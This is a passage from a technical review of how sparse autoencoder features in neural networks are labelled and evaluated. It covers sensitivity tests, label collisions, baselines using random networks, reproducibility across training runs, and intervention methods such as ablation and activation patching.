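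Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated the two possibilities by leaving out the label. For each feature, they collected the ten short excerpts that activated it most strongly and five more sampled so that stronger activations were more likely to be included. They then had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, write ten texts similar to these excerpts. If the excerpts mentioned watermelons, for example, it might write about a watermelon-eating contest. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it. In early trials, adding an automatically generated label to the instructions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the labels were sometimes too general.

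They applied the method to an SAE with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B. Most features had good sensitivity. Of 1,347 features whose labels had scored at least 0.9, 82 (about 6 per cent) had a sensitivity of at most 0.5, including 23 (about 2 per cent of the 1,347) with a sensitivity of at most 0.2. A good label score therefore usually went with good sensitivity but did not guarantee it. Across all the features tested, the correlation between label score and sensitivity was only 0.24. This is partly because the label scores are noisy, since many features with high sensitivity and low label scores looked interpretable on inspection.

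Bad imitations don't explain most of the cases in which the model's text failed to activate a feature, though the samples are small. People compared new texts with the feature's real excerpts without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79 per cent of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as "indistinguishable" from the excerpts, and 83 per cent of 24 real excerpts. They rated all 16 texts written for some other feature as weakly related or unrelated.

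The check relies on what people notice, though. A feature that is inactive on half of the texts about watermelons may be unreliable, or it may respond consistently to something narrower that people overlook, such as the way the preceding words are arranged. The label "watermelons" predicts poorly in either case, but in the second a more careful observer could write a better one.

Tian and colleagues kept a feature only if it had at least 15 activating excerpts in 2 million tokens and at least 90 per cent of those excerpts still activated it when cut to about 20 tokens. Of 10,000 features sampled from the large SAE, 2,061 remained. The results therefore provide little evidence about rare features or features that depend on a long context, whose labels may well be less reliable.

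Larger SAEs had lower average sensitivity. It was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million, and it also fell with size in all seven types of smaller SAE tested. One known cause of low sensitivity is *absorption*. If an SAE has a feature for mathematics and another for algebra, training it to use few features at once rewards leaving the mathematics feature inactive whenever the algebra feature is active. The label "mathematics" then wrongly predicts that the feature will be active on texts about algebra, although no near miss would have suggested that the label was too broad.

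### A cause of low sensitivity

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) found another cause in a common design called a TopK SAE. It gives every feature a score on each input, keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero, along with any negative scores. Suppose $k$ is 2 and three features have scores of 5.00, 1.02 and 1.01. The first two are active. If a slight change of wording shifts the last two scores to 1.00 and 1.03, the third feature replaces the second, although each score changed by only 0.02.

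To see how often this happens, they paraphrased texts and counted how many of the active features stayed active. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 with three sizes and three values of $k$, in every combination. The averages for rarely active features were:

| What varied | Settings | Share of rare features that stayed active |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features kept, $k$ | 32, 64, 128 | 0.645, 0.591, 0.497 |
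| Total features in the SAE | 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575, 0.589, 0.570 |

Keeping more features (a larger $k$) made the rare ones less stable, while the size of the SAE made little difference. Common features were much more stable throughout. A larger $k$ also let the SAE reproduce the network's state more accurately, so choosing $k$ for accuracy alone would give less stable rare features.

Whether a feature dropped out depended largely on how close its score was to the cutoff. After the paraphrase, 94.1 per cent of the active features closest to the cutoff became inactive, compared with 0.6 per cent of those furthest from it. The researchers then added a term to the training objective to keep a text's active features ranked above their closest competitors when the wording changes. On texts not used to develop this fix, it raised the stability of rare features by 8.83 percentage points,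 with little loss of accuracy.

These results don't fit easily with those of Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity fell with the size of the SAE and rose slightly when more features were active at once. This may be because Tian and colleagues' largest SAEs were about 80 times bigger, because they tested on new texts rather than paraphrases, or because they averaged over all the features that passed their filters. Running both tests on the same SAEs would help show which difference is responsible.

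Paraphrasing an input also tests whether a feature stays active when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Some features legitimately respond to wording, as Huang, Jiang and colleagues note. A feature for the word "purchase" should become inactive when a paraphrase replaces it with "buy".

### Labels revised by experiment

Like Quine's linguist, a language model can now think of a revealing case and try it. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which GPT-5 reads ten top-activating excerpts and proposes four candidate labels. It then writes a text that should activate the feature if a label is right, runs the text through the network and checks the activation. Depending on the result, it accepts, rejects or revises the label, or tries another text. The final description can include all the accepted labels, which suits polysemantic features.

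The method corrected some labels that would have remained too broad with top inputs alone. One Neuronpedia label was "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The system tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and concluded that the feature responds to "can't". Another label referred to locks in computer programs, which keep two processes from changing the same data at once. The system tested "He turned the lock on the door" and examples in several programming languages, and confirmed that only the code activated the feature.

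Han and colleagues compared the final labels with labels that GPT-5 wrote from the same excerpts without testing them. They used ten features from each of four layers in three language models. One score measures whether new texts written from a label activate the feature. Averaged over the twelve layers, this score was 0.30 for the untested labels and 0.59 for the final ones. The score for predicting activations on existing texts rose less, from 0.64 to 0.71.

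The larger gain is on a test that resembles what the system does while it revises a label, and that test favours narrow labels. If a feature responds to "can't" and to several other things, texts written from a label that mentions only "can't" will still activate it every time. The gain was modest on the second score, which better measures what a narrow label leaves out. The figures for individual layers are also rough, because each is based on ten features. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a similar cycle of proposing, testing and refining labels, and also measures accuracy on real activations.

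Labels can predict a feature's activity well in a field where independent facts are available to check them. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) studies a network that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists have recorded in public databases what many positions in these chains do. A short program can therefore check whether a label such as "active at positions that bind zinc" correctly predicts where a feature is active.

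The researchers first tested whether a feature's examples had anything in common, without using a label. They showed a language model four stretches of protein that activated the feature and one that did not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. For 17 of 141 features, it was right at least half the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. In a separate step, the same model wrote a description of each of the 17, and the researchers turned the descriptions into predictions before looking at the results.

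Every description named the right kind of amino acid, as expected, since the model's input included which amino acids activated the feature. Sixteen descriptions also made a testable claim about context, and 11 of these claims held up. The researchers compared each position only with others that had the same kind of amino acid, so a feature that only detected histidine, for example, would not have passed as a detector of zinc-binding sites. The model's input also included some database entries, but excluding the proteins in its input did not change which claims held up.

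One feature responded to histidine in a sequence of three amino acids that is typical of kinases, a family of enzymes. In proteins containing that sequence, the feature was active on no other histidine. But it was active on only 9 of the 23 such sequences in the collection, so a reader who used the label to predict when it was active would be wrong about more than half of them.

The five claims about context that failed sounded as plausible as the others, and four of them belonged to features that mostly tracked an amino acid. The odd-one-out test would not have revealed this. A simple rule that used only amino acids did slightly better on the test than the language model and passed 16 of the same 17 features, so the test mostly measured whether a feature preferred one amino acid.

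### Grades of evidence

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies of SAEs and proposed a scale for the evidence behind different claims about a feature. For a label, the grades are:

| Grade | Evidence for the label |
|---|---|
| Weak | It fits selected examples that activate the feature. |
| Moderate | It predicts activation on new examples, both positive and negative. |
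| Stronger | It survives near misses and counterexamples, and it distinguishes the feature from similar ones. |

A label based only on the inputs that activate a feature most strongly gets the lowest grade, however obvious it seems. The middle grade covers a wide range because it has no rule for choosing negative examples. It would include both a label with a perfect score on five random excerpts and a label tested on thousands of texts.

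The label for "can't" has stronger support, because deliberate attempts to refute it failed. But the top grade also requires that the label fit this feature better than it fits similar features, and Han and colleagues did not test whether other features in the same network respond to "can't" too.

Lamsiyah and colleagues add that when a test changes a text and expects the feature to stay active, the change must preserve the property the label describes. A feature for the past tense should respond to many verbs, so changing the verb but not the tense is a fair test of that label. Changing "can't" to "cannot" preserves the meaning of a sentence, but the label for the "can't" feature predicts that the feature will become inactive. A paraphrase test would therefore count a correct prediction as a failure.

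## Whether a label picks out one feature of the model

Even if a label passes every test on near-miss inputs, dozens of other features may fit it equally well. The feature may also appear in only one training run of the SAE, or be of a kind that also appears in untrained networks. These problems don't necessarily lower the label's score, because detection scoring only checks one label against one feature's activations.

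### Labels that many features share

In the preprint *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, independent researcher McCann (2026) counted how often experts gave different features the same label. The 722 SAE features came from two language models, Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia 70M. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) had released the labels with their paper *Sparse Feature Circuits*.

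The 722 features had only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1 per cent of the features shared a label with at least one other. The experts had called 101 of them "plural nouns". (McCann's separate counts for the two models, 470 and 277, don't add up to 722 even after he removes one duplicate, so the exact percentages are a little uncertain.)

McCann also calculated how much a label narrows down the choice of feature. Picking one feature out of 722 takes $\log_2 722$, or 9.50, bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the candidates. If $n_a$ features share label $a$, somebody who has read the label still needs $\log_2 n_a$ bits. The average over all $N$ features is

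$$H(F \mid A) = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N} \log_2 n_a$$

This shortfall comes to 2.85 bits, so the labels supply the other 6.65. It is the same uncertainty as in a choice among about seven ($2^{2.85}$) equally likely features. The label "plural nouns" alone contributes 101/722 × 6.66, or 0.93 bits, nearly a third of the shortfall.

The calculation assumes that the reader knows only the label. In practice, a researcher also knows which model and layer a feature comes from. The 101 "plural nouns" features are spread over 18 places in the two models, an average of between five and six per place, so knowing the place narrows the candidates a lot. It doesn't narrow them at all for the label "she", because all ten features with that label come from a single place.

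The features were also an unusual sample. Marks and colleagues were studying how a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects, for example after "The secretaries near the cars". They selected features that affected the choice between a singular and a plural verb, and many such features will relate to plural nouns. They also studied a classifier that used gender as a clue to profession, which may be where "she" and "he" came from. The fifteen most common labels are all about nouns, verbs or pronouns. A random sample of 722 features would probably share labels less often. But a full SAE has many more features, and labels of about three words, the average here, can't distinguish hundreds of thousands of features.

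Marks and colleagues grouped features with the same role in their diagrams, such as those that detect a plural subject. Shared labels are useful for this, so the labels did not need to be unique. Some of their notes record differences that the labels leave out. For example, different "plural nouns" features were active in algebra, in scientific text and code, or in several languages. Sharing a label is a mistake only when someone treats it as the name of a single feature and writes that the model uses "the plural-noun feature".

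McCann expects different features to share a label even more often when language models write the labels, but did not measure this. Such labels might rarely match word for word, though, because they could be longer and more varied. Counting identical labels also misses those that differ in wording but hardly in meaning, such as "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases).

McCann's remedy is to compare each feature with its neighbours, meaning the $k$ other features that are active on the most similar sets of texts. For feature $f$ and a neighbour $g$, a judge model reads $f$'s label and two texts. The first, $t^+$, activates $f$ but not $g$, and the second, $t^-$, activates $g$ but not $f$. The label's score is how often the judge thinks the first text is likelier to activate $f$:

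$$S(f) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{g} P\bigl[\, J(t^+) > J(t^-) \,\bigr]$$

Here $J(t)$ is the probability the judge gives to $f$ being active on text $t$. Suppose $f$ responds to plural nouns in algebra and $g$ to plural nouns in recipes. The label "plural nouns" fits both texts, so the judge can only guess and the score is about 0.5. With the label "plural nouns in algebra", the score should be close to 1. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, this method takes about 32 times as many judgements as a single detection score. McCann has not yet tried the method on real labels.

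An easier proposal is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. This would divide the score of "plural nouns" by 101, but adding a different meaningless word to each label would restore the full score. It would also penalise a label that correctly describes features that repeat from layer to layer, and McCann accepts that such features may exist.

### Networks that have learned nothing

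If a score measures what a network has learned, it should be low for a network that hasn't learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. (Transformers are the design that most large language models use.) They trained SAEs on each model and on versions with random weights. One version had the weights from before training. In another, they replaced every weight with a random number but kept the overall spread of each layer's weights.

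They also needed a case in which labels should fail, so they took the trained model and replaced the numbers that represent each token with fresh noise every time the token occurred. The model then received different numbers for the word "dog" each time, and nothing in a text could reliably activate a feature.

For each SAE, a language model labelled 100 randomly chosen features and then judged whether highlighted tokens activated them. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the noise version were close to chance. The results for other sizes were mostly similar, but the gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest model, where the random versions scored relatively low.

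The labels of the random versions may well be correct. Even with random weights, a network gives each token its own set of numbers, so an SAE can find a direction for the token "dog", and "the word 'dog'" is then a true label. Such structure also survives later layers. Suppose a state is a sum of a few directions, $h = \sum_i z_i d_i$, and the next layer multiplies it by a random matrix $W$:

$$W h = \sum_i z_i \, (W d_i)$$

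The result is a sum of just as few directions, with the same activations $z_i$. Real layers do more than multiply, but in small simulations Heap and colleagues found that random layers seemed to preserve this kind of structure and perhaps add to it.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained model and the random versions when they measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. A feature that responds only to "dog" has a spread of zero, and one that responds to many words for animals has a high spread. The spread increased from layer to layer in the trained model but stayed low in the random versions. Training therefore produced more abstract features, but the label scores did not reflect this.

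Heap and colleagues do not rule out that SAEs find something of interest in trained models, and they accept that a random network does a simple kind of computation, which an SAE might describe faithfully. Earlier, however, Anthropic had found that the scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Karvonen and colleagues had found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. The overlap between trained and random models may therefore depend on the kind of data. Words recur in any text, so a network can have a readable "dog" feature without training, but useful patterns in chess may not be visible in the input in the same way.

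### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. An SAE feature has two sets of weights. The encoder weights determine which inputs activate it, and the decoder weights are the direction it adds when the SAE rebuilds the layer's state. Korznikov and colleagues tried three restrictions:

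- The decoder directions stay at their random starting values.
- The decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)
- The encoder weights stay random, and the SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, labels for an ordinary SAE's features correctly predicted whether a text activated the feature 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Labels for the SAE whose directions stayed near their random start were right 88 per cent of the time. That SAE also explained 79 per cent of the variation in the layer's states, compared with 85 per cent for an ordinary SAE of a second design. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful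 features.

That conclusion is sound, but the version with the best scores is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The layer has 2,304 dimensions, so a random start is nearly perpendicular to almost any direction the SAE might need to learn. Training can therefore raise the similarity to such a direction from about 0 to 0.6, which leaves plenty of room for learning. The stricter restrictions reduced performance much more. The SAE explained only 58 per cent of the variation with an entirely random decoder, and 60 per cent with a random encoder.

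For labels, the random encoder is the most relevant comparison, since a label describes which inputs activate a feature. About 30 per cent of the features with random encoders had labels that were right more than 70 per cent of the time. The ordinary SAE's labels were right 90 per cent of the time on average, but 30 per cent is still a sizeable minority for features with untrained encoders. In BERT, too, random directions often had coherent top inputs. The test was also easy because the texts that did not activate the feature were random. Using near misses instead might have widened the gap between ordinary and random SAEs.

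Korznikov and colleagues present the result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They suggest that a new design should clearly beat these baselines before anyone treats its scores as evidence of learning.

### Two runs, two sets of features

An SAE starts from random weights, so researchers can train it twice on the same data and compare the results. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two SAEs trained on a layer of Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 features and received the same data in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights.

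An SAE's features have no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times. The SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features. In a larger model, Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 features shared 30 per cent.

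Comparing more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine, about 35 per cent of the features in each still had no match in any of the other eight. The proportion of features that matched fell with SAE size and rose with longer training. It was also higher for an older design that penalises the total size of the activations instead of fixing how many features are active.

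Unmatched features had worse labels on average, but some had very good ones. In one SAE, a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases had a label with a detection score of 0.865. Its partner in the other SAE responded to short strings of characters inside longer words, and their similarity was only 0.10. Someone who trained only the second SAE might never have learned that the first feature existed.

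Each SAE may find a different part of a much longer list of true features. Or there may be no single list, because the same states can be written as sums of different sets of features.

### Properties, objects or single photographs

A made-up layer with four units shows how this second possibility could arise. Suppose that 1,000 photographs each show a red ball, a red box, a blue ball or a blue box. The first two units are 1 for red and for blue, the last two are 1 for a ball and for a box, and every other value is 0. The state is then (1, 0, 1, 0) for a red ball and (0, 1, 0, 1) for a blue box, apart from tiny differences between photographs. An SAE could describe these states in at least three ways:

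| What a feature stands for | Number of features | Active on each photograph | Total activation per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| A property, such as "red" | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| An object, such as "red ball" | 4 | 1 | 1.41 |
| A single photograph | 1,000 | 1 | about 1.41 |

The "red ball" feature has the direction (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0), and an activation of 1.41 reproduces the state. The first two descriptions are exact except for the tiny differences, and the third captures those too. Labels would get perfect scores in all three, because a reader would see that "red" is active on everything red and that "red ball" is active on every red ball and nothing else.

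Training an SAE to keep few features active favours features for objects over features for properties, because each photograph then needs one active feature instead of two. The SAE's training creates this preference regardless of what the network does next. If the next layer uses only the first unit to name the colour, the network uses "red". If the next layer has a unit that becomes active only when the first and third units are both at 1, the network uses "red ball" as well. The states are the same in both cases, so studying them would not show which features the network uses.

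### How the size of the SAE changes its features

Ten colours and ten shapes give 20 properties but 100 possible objects. An SAE with only 20 features would have to use them for properties, while a large enough one could give each object its own feature. Real SAEs show something similar.

Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the smaller SAE, so it must have been missing information. Others could replace features it already had. The researchers then trained another SAE on the directions of an existing one, to break each direction into parts. Features of a large SAE often turned out to be combinations of features from a smaller one, as "red ball" combines "red" and "ball", so they are not the smallest possible pieces. Leask and colleagues suggest looking for other ways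 to find such pieces, or choosing the SAE size that suits the task.

Researchers use the term *feature splitting* for when one feature of a small SAE becomes several in a larger one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues measured this in *A is for Absorption* (2024) using the first letters of words, for which the right answer is always known. They used the single most useful SAE feature to predict whether a word begins with a given letter, then used two. If the second feature improves the prediction sharply, the SAE has probably split the letter between them. In one of their SAEs, this happened with L but not with N. Splitting was more common in SAEs that kept fewer features active.

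Chanin and colleagues also studied absorption, which can leave a mathematics feature inactive on texts about algebra. Suppose the state on the token "lion" is the sum of a direction for words that begin with L and a direction for lions:

$$h(\text{lion}) = d_{\text{L}} + d_{\text{lion}}$$

An SAE with one feature for each direction needs two active features here. If the second feature's direction is instead $d_{\text{L}} + d_{\text{lion}}$, one active feature is enough, and the L feature can stay inactive. The state still includes the information that the word begins with L, so the exception at "lion" comes from the SAE's training and not from the language model. Absorption was more common in SAEs with more features and in SAEs that kept fewer features active.

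### Which features come back

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) asked whether some kinds of feature return from run to run more reliably than others. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different seed. They counted a feature as returning in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. About 52 per cent of features returned in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent returned in at most 5 per cent. Longer training reduced the second group to about 8 per cent, where it levelled off.

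The features that kept returning were mostly responsible for reconstructing the layer's state and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones were active less often and tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of their labels, compared with 11.3 per cent for stable features. Stable features also had higher detection scores. A label's wording can therefore help predict whether its feature will return. A language model given only the labels predicted this correctly 88 per cent of the time.

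Unstable features rarely returned individually, but together they occupied much the same region of the layer's space in every run, so they were not pure noise. The same thing happened with artificial data in which 80 of the true features had unrelated directions and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 almost perfectly every time, while features in the plane came back only about a quarter of the time. A plane can be described with many sets of axes, and each run seems to end up with a different set. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this accounts for every unstable feature in a real model.

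Reproducible features are not necessarily correct. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial states from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 features on them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the TopK design recovered 43 per cent of the true features. Three other designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them common ones, although every design explained about 71 per cent of the variation. If SAEs were just finding different parts of the true list, an SAE of this size should have matched far more of it. JumpReLU, one of the three that did badly, had been more stable than TopK in the GPT-2 experiments. This suggests that runs can agree on the wrong features, although the comparison mixes artificial and real states.

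Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened without them. In seven of ten models, the most important features were less likely than random ones to reappear in another run. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

They trace this to a few extremely large activations that many language models produce. In the models they studied, these activations put between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variation in the states along a single direction. Suppose the state is (10, 0). One feature with the direction (1, 0) and an activation of 10 reproduces it. Two features with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) and activations of 8.33 each also reproduce it, because their second components cancel. Removing either one leaves the other's second component in the result,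 which makes both look important. A TopK SAE limits only how many features are active, which does not favour the single feature over the pair, and different runs learn different combinations.

A penalty on the total size of the activations favours the first solution, where the total is 10 rather than 16.7. When Delisle and Tan added one, the share of GPT-2's top 50 features that had a match rose from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent. Removing the dominant direction from the states before training also raised the share, to between 73 and 99.5 per cent in the affected models. But the share among all features stayed between 44 and 68 per cent.

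This fits the finding by Gerasimov and colleagues, because they removed large random groups of stable or unstable features instead of looking at the most damaging 50. Even in Delisle and Tan's models, more important features were slightly more likely to return when the ranking covered every feature. The practical danger is with the top-ranked features, which researchers are most likely to pick out and label.

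The features an SAE finds also depend on how much data it is trained on. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on the states for 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features with a close match in the largest run rose with the amount of data, from 2.2 to 16.9 and then 28.9 per cent. Label scores did not rise in the same way, and SAEs trained on less data sometimes scored higher. In one pair of only moderately similar features, the label from the smaller run described medical topics, particularly cancer, while the label from the largest run described mathematical expressions and code. A researcher who used label scores to decide when to stop training could therefore stop long before the features had stabilised.

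### Features of the data and features of the model

A *feature of the data* is a regularity in the inputs that someone can read off the network's states. A *feature of the model* is a distinction that the network has learned to make and uses. The same feature can be both. A direction for dogs may reflect how photographs of dogs resemble one another, and later layers may also use it to name the animal. But a feature of the data need not be a feature of the model, since the SAE features of the random Pythia models had readable labels although those models had learned nothing.

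An SAE learns only from the network's states, which depend on the inputs as well as the network. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if two features always occur together in the training data, an SAE trained only to reconstruct the states can't reliably separate them without further assumptions. If every furry animal in the data stands on grass, the SAE may learn one feature for both fur and grass, even if the network has a separate direction for each and would respond differently to a dog on snow. Labels for the SAE's features then have the same ambiguity as the list of top inputs.

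Whether a feature recurs across training runs provides some evidence about the model. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features recurred, although many still had high detection scores. In that comparison, checking several runs revealed a difference that the labels did not show. But a feature could also recur because all the runs have the same training objective. In the example with coloured balls and boxes, every SAE might learn "red ball" even if the network used only "red".

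Someone who only needs a predictive label, for example to find passages about dogs, can use any feature that is reliably active on those passages, whether or not the model uses it. Paulo and Belrose therefore recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way of dividing up a layer's states, rather than as a complete list of what the model uses. A claim that the model represents dogs with a particular feature needs evidence about the model's computation.

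Passing a control doesn't show that the model uses a feature as its label implies. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test that accepts an SAE feature if it is active more than four times as often as expected before a particular next token. The test correctly rejected all 16 deliberately meaningless features, including random directions and scrambled copies of real ones. But when the researchers removed the features most strongly associated with a token, only 45 per cent had a clear, specific effect on the model's prediction of that token, compared with 0.5 per cent of comparison features that were active about as often. The association was therefore informative, but for more than half of the features, the removals didn't confirm that the model used them as labelled.

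## Changing a feature and watching the output

A feature's activation depends on the layers before it, but how it affects the output depends on later layers. The inputs that activate a feature most strongly are evidence only about its activation, so a label based on them can predict perfectly when the feature is active without describing its effect on the output.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model feature whose top inputs concern competition in business and finance, such as bidding, but which makes words about war more likely. Phrases such as "bidding war" and "trade war" connect the two. An observer who saw only the top inputs would probably label the feature "business competition", which describes when it is active but not how it affects the model's output.

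Researchers test a feature's effect by intervening on it. They set its activation by hand, let the rest of the network run as usual and compare the new output with the original.

### Removing, amplifying and swapping

Suppose a layer's state is $h$, and a feature with direction $d$ has activation $a$. An intervention replaces $a$ with a new value $a'$:

$$h' = h + (a' - a)\, d$$

The main interventions differ in where $a'$ comes from.

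- *Removal*, or ablation, sets the activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. It tests whether the output depended on the feature.
- *Amplification*, or steering, raises the activation, often far above its usual range. It tests what the feature can make the network do.
- *Swapping*, or activation patching, uses the activation from a different input. It tests whether the feature carries the information that distinguishes the two inputs.

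*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains swapping activations with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher runs the model on the first prompt, stores the activations of one part of the network, and puts them into the same part while the model runs on the second. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that part seems to matter for recalling where a landmark is.

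The choice of $a'$ can change the result. Suppose a classifier's score for "dog" is three times the activation of a fur unit plus the activation of an ear unit. On one photograph the activations are 0.9 and 0.8, so the score is 3.5. Setting the fur unit to zero lowers the score to 0.8, but setting it to an average of 0.3 lowers it only to 1.7. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) reports the opposite in some real networks, where setting units to their average did more damage than setting them to zero. Two researchers who "remove" the same unit may therefore disagree about how much it matters if they use different values of $a'$.

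### Testing a label by swapping

Huang and colleagues' activation test found many errors in the best-scored labels for GPT-2 XL. They also used swapping to test whether the units do what their labels suggest. This second test requires a task that depends on the labelled concept and that the model always gets right.

The worked example uses the prompt "The year after Y is", which the model completes with Y + 1. To test a unit labelled "years", a researcher runs the model on a source prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and records the unit's activation. The researcher then runs the model on a base prompt, "The year after 2023 is", and replaces the unit's activation with the recorded one. If the unit carries the year, the model should answer 2001. If the model still answers 2024, it doesn't rely on that unit for the year in this task.

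In symbols, for a base prompt $b$ and a source prompt $s$, the label passes if

$$\tau\bigl(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)\bigr) = \tau\bigl(M(s)\bigr)$$

Here $M(s)$ is the model's ordinary run on $s$, $z$ is the activation of unit $a$ in that run, $M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)$ is the run on $b$ with the unit held at $z$, and $\tau$ selects the relevant part of the output, such as the next word. A label fully passes only if the condition holds for every pair of prompts, so the researchers scored each label by the share of pairs for which it held.

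The test used common concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, which covered the labels of about 80,000 units. Each concept had two tasks. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb into the past tense and naming a country's capital.

They ranked the units in three ways and swapped many at once, from the top 1 per cent to all of them. One ranking used GPT-4's labels and their scores, and another was random. The third favoured units that were strongly active on the relevant tokens in the test prompts and weakly active on other tokens.

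Swapping units selected using GPT-4's labels usually worked about as well as swapping random ones. Labels about numbers did better than random selection, but still far worse than the third ranking.

The success of the third ranking shows that activations can help find units that affect the output. This ranking had an advantage over GPT-4's labels because it used activations on the test prompts themselves, while GPT-4 wrote each label from five top excerpts. It also compared relevant tokens with irrelevant ones, which a list of top inputs can't do. In the first layer, the top fifth of units on this ranking accounted for 80 per cent of the effect. That is still hundreds of units, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single unit changed the model's answer.

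A label may still be correct after it fails a test. A unit labelled "numbers" might detect numbers in the first layer or help compare them in a middle layer, and a test that uses a task requiring only one of these functions could miss the other. Huang and colleagues treat one success as strong evidence for a label and each failure as a reason to be less confident in it.

### Selective units and important units

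Before language models wrote labels, researchers often singled out units that responded mainly to one class of image. Morcos and colleagues measured this *class selectivity* as

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on its strongest class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average on all the others. A unit that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. One that is active only on dogs has a selectivity of 1.

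In one study, researchers removed units one at a time and measured how much worse the network's predictions became. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage. The negative correlation came almost entirely from early layers and was absent in later ones. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing others.

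Morcos and colleagues warn that studying highly selective units, or synthesising the input that most activates a unit, may mislead people about how a network works. But they measured selectivity for classes, not features. A unit that detects fur would respond to dogs, cats and bears, so it would score low on their measure even if all its top images showed fur.

Overall accuracy can also hide a unit's effect. If removing a unit lowers a network's accuracy by 10 percentage points on one class out of 1,000, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.01 points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured accuracy on each class separately and found that some units mattered a good deal for particular classes, as the "snow" unit did for ski resorts. The damage was also more concentrated on particular classes when a unit was removed than when a random direction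 was. For overall accuracy, units had only a small advantage over random directions.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, note two complications in this kind of evidence. The class that suffers is not always the one for which the unit is selective, and other classes may improve enough to leave overall accuracy unchanged. They also object that removal can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units in the first place, since training has already adapted the rest of the network to them. They therefore changed the training objective:

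$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\, \mu_{SI}$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity of the units outside the output layer. A negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ encourages it.

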